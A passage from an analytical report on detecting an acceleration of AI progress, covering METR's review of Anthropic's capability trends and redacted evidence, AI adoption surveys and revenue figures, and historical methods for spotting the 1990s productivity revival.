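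The timing makes a fluke less likely. Suspicion of a speed-up arose in April, so the models released afterward provided new data to test it. If Mythos had been an isolated high reading, estimates should have fallen as these models arrived. Instead, the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The figure in the document on Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. These estimates share most of their data, so they aren't separate confirmations.

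### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that a majority of the evidence it had found most informative was removed. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

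Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate but have to take the overall judgment largely on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had been offered a job at Anthropic and declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. As thezvi notes, the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so a reader who trusts METR can treat its change of mind as a sign that the hidden evidence was fairly strong, but can't tell how strong.

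### Unreleased models and the delay for outsiders

Three unreleased models contributed to the higher estimate. METR called them Models 2, 3 and 4, and their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. They were the newest points in the series, so they had a large influence on its final slope, but they only raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If the Haiku 5.5 figure is right, a speed-up could be seen without internal data.

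Outsiders see each model later than its developer does. If the lag is always three months, the public series has the same slope as the internal one, but a doubling that takes five months to detect inside the company takes eight months to detect outside. Twelve months after a break, an outsider can see only nine months of data since the break. The standard error of their estimate is then about 54 percent larger than the developer's, because the error is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 3/2.

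A change in the lag between finishing a model and releasing it distorts the rate of progress that outsiders see. If a company's internal pace has doubled, but delays for safety reasons lengthen the lag from one month to three over the next year, outsiders see only ten months' worth of internal progress in those twelve months, and the doubling looks like an increase of two-thirds. If the internal pace is steady and hurried releases shorten the lag from three months to one, outsiders see fourteen months' worth, and progress looks 17 percent faster than it is.

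The size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter who redrew METR's chart (dprkay, 2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models. Their scores differed from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Model 4 scored so well that dprkay took it to be a model of Mythos's size.

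What companies say in public can lag behind their internal estimates too. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version learned that the factor was below the cut-off of 2, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

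METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In his statement, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress. On 4 December, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published some of its internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on common limits for AI developers. The article gave trends for the ECI and for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Its charts included unreleased models from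 August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Loss is available earlier than benchmark scores, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If companies published it promptly, outsiders could detect a speed-up before the models came out. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning. A speed-up from better reinforcement learning, such as the one reasoning models brought in 2024, could leave the loss trend unchanged.

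### A jump with a steeper slope

METR's chart, like Epoch AI's analysis of 2024, could show both a jump and a change of slope. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart with different trend lines. A jump alone didn't fit, because the trend after Mythos was still steeper than before. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for it to affect research.

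These figures come from one person's quick reworking of a published chart, and the scores have large errors. They illustrate how much the ratio depends on the assumed shape of the trend. A trend without a jump attributes all of Mythos's lead to the steeper slope, which overstates the slope if the model's size explains part of that lead.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. After removing the Mythos models, dprkay found that the recent line rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the trends can't continue. He suggested that Anthropic's smaller models were partly catching up, because the company could now train them on Mythos's output. His best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast. He also acknowledged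 that the apparent break might be noise that happened to match what people expected.

### Merged code, led research and staff polls

Anthropic's internal figures all rose in 2026, but they measure activity or opinion, which are indirectly related to the pace of progress. In the second quarter, contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate from this how much more each researcher was achieving. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

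In one simple model of this kind, a researcher's output depends on code and other work, with code given a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The result depends on the assumed quality of the code. If AI agents write twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by only 59 percent.

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute and on software improvements, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming software supplied between half and two-thirds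 of earlier progress.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Its rate then grows with the square root of labour, so progress that is two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. The table applies both steps in the opposite direction, from labour to the overall pace:

| Increase in researchers' effective labour | Software progress | Overall pace if software supplied half of earlier progress | If it supplied two-thirds |
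|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 9 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

A doubling of researchers' output, the lower limit of Kwa's estimate, would therefore raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30 percent. An outsider would need much longer to detect that than a doubling of the pace. Cotra also expects each improvement to take more work as researchers use up the easier ideas, so the same labour gains would produce a smaller speed-up over time than the table implies. For that reason, she raised her estimate of the increase in labour needed to sustain a doubled pace to about tenfold.

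That figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR called the answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because individual gains are not the same as the company speeding up.

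The agreement between 10 and 12 adds little evidence, because Cotra's result depends heavily on how much labour matters to software progress. If labour counted for 70 percent and experiments for 30 percent, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour. If the shares were reversed, it would take 21 times as much. Almost any poll result between 3.7 and 21 would therefore have seemed to fit some version of the model.

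METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the number of respondents, the level of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

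In its own survey of AI tool users, METR (2026) asked in several ways how much more value respondents produced because of AI. One question covered March 2025, March 2026 and, as a forecast, March 2027. METR also asked how much money respondents would accept to give up the tools. Repeating such a question can help detect change even if everyone exaggerates, as long as they exaggerate equally each time. The Slack polls don't clearly meet this condition, because the model and perhaps the respondents differed between them.

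Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. It used its own models for the ratings, which could introduce an error that changes with each new model. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

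Six months is a short period on which to base such a projection, and a share that follows an S-curve always rises steeply in the middle. Claude may also lead a task without finishing it faster than a person would. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work contributed little. A rapid rise in the share that Claude leads may therefore reflect how the company organises research more than how fast that research is moving.

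### Was AI the cause?

METR estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 came from the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the overall pace was twice the old one, subtracting AI's share leaves about 1.2 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's detailed reasons are redacted.

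METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute had been growing throughout, and growth at the same rate would explain steady progress but not faster progress. 凤凰网 reports that, according to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. That is less compute than many people had assumed, but it doesn't show whether compute had begun to grow faster. dprkay pointed out that METR's conclusion might still allow for a single jump in compute at Mythos, if METR meant only that compute hadn't been doubling faster.

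Similarly, hiring could explain a speed-up only if the workforce had started to grow faster or the new researchers were unusually good. METR had the headcount data to check the first possibility. dprkay guessed that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

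In the most detailed public challenge, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was a speed-up at OpenAI, with no comparable change at Anthropic. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public ECI. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so the 2025 break could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

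Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier doubling to AI agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, so a doubling can evidently happen without them. The size of Anthropic's speed-up therefore gives little reason to prefer one cause over the other. The timing doesn't settle it either. Anthropic's account of its work dates coding agents that could write whole files to 2025–2026, so they spread during the same period as the change in pace.

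METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about late 2025 than about October 2026. METR thinks the speedup had a mix of causes at first and that AI became more important later. If the pace has been constant since October 2025, METR's view requires the other causes to have faded as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since gains from a new training method can run out. dprkay's version, in which the pace increased again during 2026, wouldn't require the other causes to fade, but it rests on very few models.

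OpenAI is a partial comparison, because its researchers also relied heavily on AI agents in 2026. By dprkay's reading of the company's chart, daily spending on agents at the 90th percentile of researchers doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August. If agents were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI should eventually show a second break too. nostalgebraist saw only one break in OpenAI's public scores, which is some evidence against attributing Anthropic's speed-up to AI. But those scores leave out OpenAI's unreleased models, and without them a recent break would be as hard to see as Anthropic's was.

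Later data should make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. If Anthropic was late to adopt a method its rival already used, its pace should stay near the new rate or slow down as the gains run out. If AI is now doing much of the research, each stronger model should speed up research further, and the AECI should curve upwards. Because Anthropic is now at the frontier, the public ECI record should also rise faster than 15 points a year if Anthropic's pace stays doubled.

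## Can adoption figures show when take-up begins to accelerate?

People and firms can take up AI faster even if AI capabilities improve at their usual rate, for instance because prices fall. But larger yearly gains in adoption don't show that this has happened, because the first half of any S-curve produces them too.

### Two ceilings with the same beginning

The usual formula for an S-curve of adoption is the logistic:

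share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt, and r is the growth rate at the start. At the midpoint, m, the share has reached half the ceiling and grows fastest, by rK/4 a year. Percentage growth, however, is highest at the start and falls from then on.

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula is approximately Ke^(−rm) × e^(rt). K and m then appear only in a single product, so early data cannot determine either of them. A ceiling three times as high produces the same early curve if the midpoint comes ln(3)/r years later. In the table, the first two curves double every year at first, and the third grows by 83 percent a year:

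| Year | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 90%, slower start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 20.4% | 37.4% | 27.5% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 66.6% | 53.7% |
| Fastest growth | Year 4.9 | Year 6.5 | Year 7.4 |

The first two curves are about a point apart after three years. Curves are harder to tell apart when the observer also has to estimate the initial growth rate. The first and third curves stay within about 0.3 points of each other for four years, even though the first is then 11 months from its fastest growth and the third is more than three years from its own. Marketing researchers face the same problem with new products, and *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* reports that no method yet accurately predicts when sales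 will peak.

On a logistic curve, percentage growth always falls, so a lasting rise in percentage growth is better evidence of a change than a rise in yearly gains.

### Take-off in new products

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied how sales of new household durables begin to grow. Sales typically stayed low for years and then rose suddenly, by more than 400 percent on average, instead of following the smooth curves drawn in textbooks. They called this sudden rise the take-off.

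Golder and Tellis defined take-off as the first year in which a product's sales growth crosses a threshold that depends on its level of sales. They used the same set of thresholds for all products. A fixed percentage would not work, because sales can triple from a tiny base without taking off, while a smaller percentage increase is enough when sales are already large. Their rule correctly identified the take-off for over 90 percent of the products.

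The lecture notes *Take-off Disruption* describe a sample of 11 durables that earlier studies had often used, 10 recent ones, and 10 more that the researchers added during peer review. The 16 products from after the Second World War took off after an average of six years, when their price had fallen to 63 percent of the original and only 1.7 percent of the market had bought them. Older products took an average of 18 years.

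To predict the date, Golder and Tellis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it hasn't done so yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz)

Here h₀(t) is the chance common to all products of the same age, z stands for factors such as price and market penetration, and β is their estimated effect. The expected error was 1.9 years for forecasts made at a product's introduction, and 1.2 years even for forecasts made one year ahead. The two researchers also acknowledged that price and penetration are not independent causes. Rising sales can lower prices, for example.

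Most AI surveys count all current users, so they show a sudden rise in new users less clearly than sales figures, which count new purchases. The share of new small businesses that pay for an AI tool in their first month is closer to a sales figure. In bank data from JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses*, this share stayed between 1.2 and 1.7 percent for firms founded from 2019 to 2023, then rose to 4.1 percent for those founded in 2024 and 6.5 percent for 2025. The break in 2024 is easy to see after five flat years, but the series covers only new small firms and has one figure a year.

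### The Census Bureau's question

The longest frequent record of AI adoption by US firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), the bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million firms into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks. About 20,000 firms replied each time in late 2025.

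*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Two years later, the figure was about 10 percent. A logistic curve through both points grows fastest in October 2026 if its ceiling is 30 percent, and in the summer of 2029 if its ceiling is 90 percent. The two curves give 6.3 and 6.1 percent for September 2024, when the survey found about 5.7 percent, so the data hardly favour either.

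In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". The old wording left out uses such as marketing and accounting, as the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, explains. It also confused some firms. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives the example of a software company, which doesn't produce goods in the way a factory does. (Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment.)

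The later figures in this table come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census data:

| Period | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Same | About 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To 26 July 2026 | Same | 21.8% |
| To 4 October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
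| To 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| To 1 November 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

Most of the apparent acceleration in adoption after September 2025 is due to the new question. Treating the figures up to July 2026 as one series makes adoption appear to speed up from about 3 points a year to about 14 after September 2025, a slope ratio of more than 4. But 7.3 of the 11.8 points came between September and mid-November, when the old pace would have added only about 0.7 points.

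No single conversion factor can make the old and new series comparable, because the effect of the new wording varies by sector. Allen found that it raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Comparing growth within each wording doesn't show whether adoption accelerated either, because the answer depends on how growth is measured. It rose from 3.9 percentage points in the old series' last year to about 8 points a year in the new series, but in relative terms it fell from 68 to 49 percent a year.

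The rewording also made it impossible to check an earlier apparent decline. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use by firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found large firms at about 41 percent under the broader question. The dip could have been noise or a real pause, but the old series ended in September 2025, so there are no comparable later readings to tell which it was.

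### A faster rise during 2026

The Census Bureau asked the same question 24 times between November 2025 and early October 2026, which is enough to test for acceleration. These estimates are calculated from Kent Applied's table and are not published Census results. The share of firms using AI rose by 5.9 percentage points a year in the first 12 surveys, a relative growth rate of 38 percent a year. In the last 12, it rose by 11.2 points a year, or 66 percent. A single logistic curve can't explain this increase, because its percentage growth rate never rises.

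Adding a curvature term to a straight line fitted to the logarithms gives an F statistic of 11.7, well above the 5 percent threshold of 4.3. Successive errors are not positively correlated, so persistent errors probably didn't produce this result. The test still somewhat overstates the evidence for a curve, because the idea of testing for one came from the same data.

An observer repeating the test after every survey would have found no signal in data up to 9 August, when F was 2.4. F first passed its threshold with the survey for the two weeks to 23 August, and reached 7.7 with the next one. The Census Bureau published its early October figure 18 days after the period it covered had ended. With the same lag, the observer would have seen the signal in September.

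The date of the change is much less certain. The best-fitting single bend is in mid-June, but any date from February to late July fits almost as well, and a smooth curve fits slightly better. The detection delay could therefore have been anywhere from about two to seven months.

Small firms may explain the speed-up. Until May 2026, use had grown only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95 percent of all firms, so most of the five-point rise between early May and early October must have come from small firms. Respondents may also have become more willing to call familiar software AI, which would raise the figures even if use hadn't changed.

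A second rewording on 19 October interrupted the series when more readings would have been useful. The survey replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after an executive order told federal agencies to do so. The share of firms answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, as IBTimes UK reported in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Nobody has established whether the new term caused the rise in "do not know" answers, so whether AI use rose or fell depends on how an analyst treats them.

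### Payments, workers and executives

Other measures of AI use in late 2025 ranged from under a fifth to over three-quarters:

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, each counted once | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
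| Firms in Ramp's data that pay for AI | October 2025 | 45% |
| Share of the workforce at firms using AI, from a survey of executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the disagreement to what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If 40 percent of these large firms and 20 percent of all other firms used AI, 20 percent of firms would use it, but 31 percent of workers would work at firms that used it.

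Weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighting raised the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the executives' figure. The rest must come from other differences. Executives may know of uses that the person filling in the Census form does not, or may feel pressure to report AI use. The surveys also differ in how much use they count. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

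Payment data avoid the faulty memories and vague questions that affect surveys, but they miss free tools. Among small business owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs, 73 percent of AI users relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Ramp's figures also cover only firms that use its services, and those firms may not resemble others. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives its adoption estimate for March 2026 as 50.4 percent, compared with 18.9 percent from the government.

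The measures differ in pace as well as level, partly because they are at different points on the S-curve. In the year to autumn 2025, use rose by 68 percent among firms in the Census data and by 31 percent among workers, but the rise in percentage points was larger among workers (9.7 against 3.9). If both followed logistic curves with a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rates r would be 0.56 a year for firms and 0.42 for workers, which are much closer than the percentage increases.

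Monthly changes are weak evidence of acceleration. When Ramp's measure rose by 0.9 points to 44.8 percent in October 2025, the company announced the result as *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. By July 2026 the measure had reached 56 percent, according to TechInformed, an average gain of over 1.2 points a month. October's gain was therefore smaller than the average over the next nine months, though changes in Ramp's method could account for the difference. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that adoption was slowing in August, while the Census series was rising faster.

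Ramp has since turned to spending per employee because it expects nearly all firms to use AI soon, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* The median adopter spent $12 per employee a month, and the top 1 percent spent $7,401, according to TechInformed. The share of firms paying for AI would not change if the median adopter began to spend as much as the top 1 percent, because each firm counts as one adopter however much it spends.

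### Revenue from two companies

Revenue does reflect heavier use, but a total for the whole industry can accelerate even if every company grows steadily. Suppose one company's revenue triples every year, starting from 20, and another's grows tenfold, starting from 9:

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total | Faster company's share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
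| 0 | 20 | 9 | 29 | – | – |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 5.2 times | 31% |
| 2 | 180 | 900 | 1,080 | 7.2 times | 60% |
| 3 | 540 | 9,000 | 9,540 | 8.8 times | 83% |

If one company's revenue triples each year and another's grows tenfold, the growth factor of their combined revenue is the average of 3 and 10, weighted by each company's share of revenue at the start of the year. As the faster company's share increases, the average moves towards 10. On a logarithmic chart, each company's revenue is a straight line, but the total curves upward. A test for a change in trend would eventually find one in the total, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

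Real revenue has followed a similar pattern. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. He attributed the faster growth mainly to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times.

Composition can't explain all of the 2026 figure. According to Todd, Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI. When two companies of equal size grow 3 and 10 times a year, their total grows at an annualised rate of about 5.5 times, the square root of 3 × 10. Even if OpenAI grew 4 times a year, the rate would be only 6.3 times. The rest came from faster growth at Anthropic, whose revenue rose at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted that this could last, because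 there wasn't enough computing power to meet the demand.

He therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic kept its tenfold growth once it had most of the revenue, or slowed to OpenAI's pace. Ramp's August data offer a partial early sign. The share of firms paying Anthropic reached 43.8 percent but rose by only 0.34 points that month. If the share kept rising this slowly, Anthropic's revenue from these firms could keep growing quickly only through higher spending by existing customers.

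## Would official statistics and markets show an AI boom early?

If AI raises output throughout the economy, the figures for productivity, jobs and investment will show it, but probably late. US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, but most forecasters didn't accept that the trend had changed until 2000. Financial markets can move faster than official statistics, but only when investors already expect a boom.

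### The productivity revival of the 1990s

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In US business outside farming, it grew by close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5 percent until 1995, and by about 3 percent again from 1996, as Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* in 2006. Quarterly growth varies much more. In 43 percent of quarters since 1947, the annualised rate was above 5 percent or below zero.

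Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the data that economists had each January, along with forecasts of long-run productivity growth by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a survey of professional forecasters. All figures are percent a year:

| Data as of January | Growth in 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | CBO forecast | Survey forecast |
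|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | – | – | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | – | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In the official data available in January 1998, productivity growth averaged 1.1 percent over the three latest years. That matched the trend rate that the economist Alan Blinder had estimated in 1997 from the previous 23 years, so the data still showed no speed-up. Two years of revisions raised the growth rate for 1996 from 0.7 to 2.5 percent. An earlier revision had lowered the rate for 1994 from 2.2 to 0.5 percent between January 1995 and January 1996, around the time that statisticians changed their indexing method.

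Forecasts rose most in early 2000, after a comprehensive revision of the national accounts. New methods in that revision added 0.4 percentage points a year to output growth in 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998, so by themselves they made the speed-up smaller. Professional forecasters said the revision had raised their long-run estimates by about 0.2 points, but their average forecast rose by 0.7 points that year.

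Many economists still doubted that the change would last. Robert Gordon attributed about half of it to the business cycle. In September 1999, Plosser pointed out that the gains were not broad across sectors and cited international evidence and measurement problems. Kahn and Rich date wide acceptance of a lasting change to the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed fairly strong even though the boom had ended.

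This delay was reasonable. Edge and colleagues note that the change in trend productivity growth is about as large as the standard deviation of productivity growth, so the revival was a shift of about one standard deviation. A CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 50 readings takes an average of 4.8 readings to detect a shift of that size, or almost five years at one reading a year. Starting in 1996, it would on average have detected the revival in late 2000, even without allowing for data revisions.

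### Three formal methods

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, the Kalman filter, described how forecasters changed their minds:

new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain, λ, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in trend. It depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the temporary fluctuations. Edge and colleagues used a yearly gain of 0.115, which implies that a typical yearly change in trend is about an eighth as large as the fluctuations. A forecaster who expected 1.3 percent growth and saw 2.8 percent would raise her estimate of the trend to only 1.47 percent. If growth stayed at 2.8 percent, her estimate would take almost six years to move halfway there.

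With a gain of 0.219, she would get halfway in under three years, but would also react more to temporary fluctuations. Her estimate would have risen by 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004, whereas published forecasts rose by about 1 point. Even the published forecasts overshot at first. The CBO's forecast reached 2.7 percent in January 2001, when growth for 2000 was estimated at 4.4 percent, and fell to 2.2 percent a year later. Later revisions reduced the 2000 figure to 2.8 percent.

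Kahn and Rich instead used a Markov-switching model with two regimes, one with trend productivity growth of 2.9 percent and the other with 1.3 percent. They combined productivity with workers' real pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked, because standard growth theory implies that the three share a long-run trend. A fourth series, hours worked, helped them separate that trend from the business cycle.

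The reported detection delay depends on the data and the assumed onset. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) estimated the probability of the high-growth regime at 45 percent with data up to the second quarter of 1998, 63 percent one quarter later, and over 90 percent with data up to early 1999. They concluded that their method would have detected the change within one quarter, but they used revised data and estimated the model's parameters from the whole period up to 2002. Another version of the paper gives a delay of up to two years.

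For their 2006 article, they repeated the exercise with the data available each August. The probability rose distinctly in the 1998 data, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the later estimate. Their model dates the change to 1997, so they describe this as a first sign within one year and a conclusive one within two. Counting from the start of 1996, the first sign took more than two and a half years and the conclusive one more than three and a half. The model also had an advantage that no forecaster had in 1996, because its designers already knew that growth had returned to its earlier rate when they chose to include two regimes.

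The additional series sped up detection but also caused false signals. A model using only productivity and hours could not establish the change decisively, but it gave fewer and smaller false signals than the full model. Most false signals came during recoveries from recessions, when productivity often rises temporarily. In the third quarter of 2005, weak pay figures raised the model's probability of a return to slow growth. The government later revised pay upwards, and the probability fell below 5 percent.

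This method could fail in an AI boom because it assumes that pay and productivity grow together in the long run. If AI replaces labour, pay could lag far behind output. Weak pay might then lower the model's estimate of productivity growth, as it did in 2005.

Conventional break tests need even more data after the change. Hansen illustrated them in 2001 with productivity growth in durable-goods manufacturing. The monthly series runs from March 1947 to April 2001, according to the documentation for the data, *US Labor Productivity*. A search for a break that leaves out the last 15 percent of these months would stop in early 1993, three years before the usual date of the productivity revival. Edge and colleagues tested yearly data up to 2003 for a single break. If there were no break, a result as strong as theirs would occur about 10 percent of the time for nonfarm business and about 1 percent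 of the time with farms included. But a test for one break is poorly suited to this history, because growth slowed and later recovered.

New data would change economists' estimates of the trend even if statisticians never corrected old figures. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that changes in estimates of the US productivity trend come mostly from new growth figures rather than corrections to old ones. Orphanides and van Norden had found the same for the output gap.

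### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can also reduce measured productivity before raising it. To use AI well, firms may have to redesign their work, train staff and connect their software. Official statistics record much of the spending on these changes as a current expense instead of an investment, so the hours count as work but the new procedures and skills don't count as output. Later, these unrecorded assets help produce goods and services that do count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve.

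Suppose an economy always works 100 hours, and each hour produces either one unit of ordinary output or one unit of new procedures. From the following year, each unit of procedures adds half a unit of ordinary output a year:

| Year | Hours spent on procedures | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if procedures counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | −2.0% | 0% |
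| 2 | 4 | 97 | −1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 99 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Official statistics would show productivity falling for two years while the economy was becoming more productive. By year 4, they would show about twice the actual growth rate, partly because workers were moving back from building procedures to making ordinary output. An observer could therefore miss the start of a boom and later overestimate its pace.

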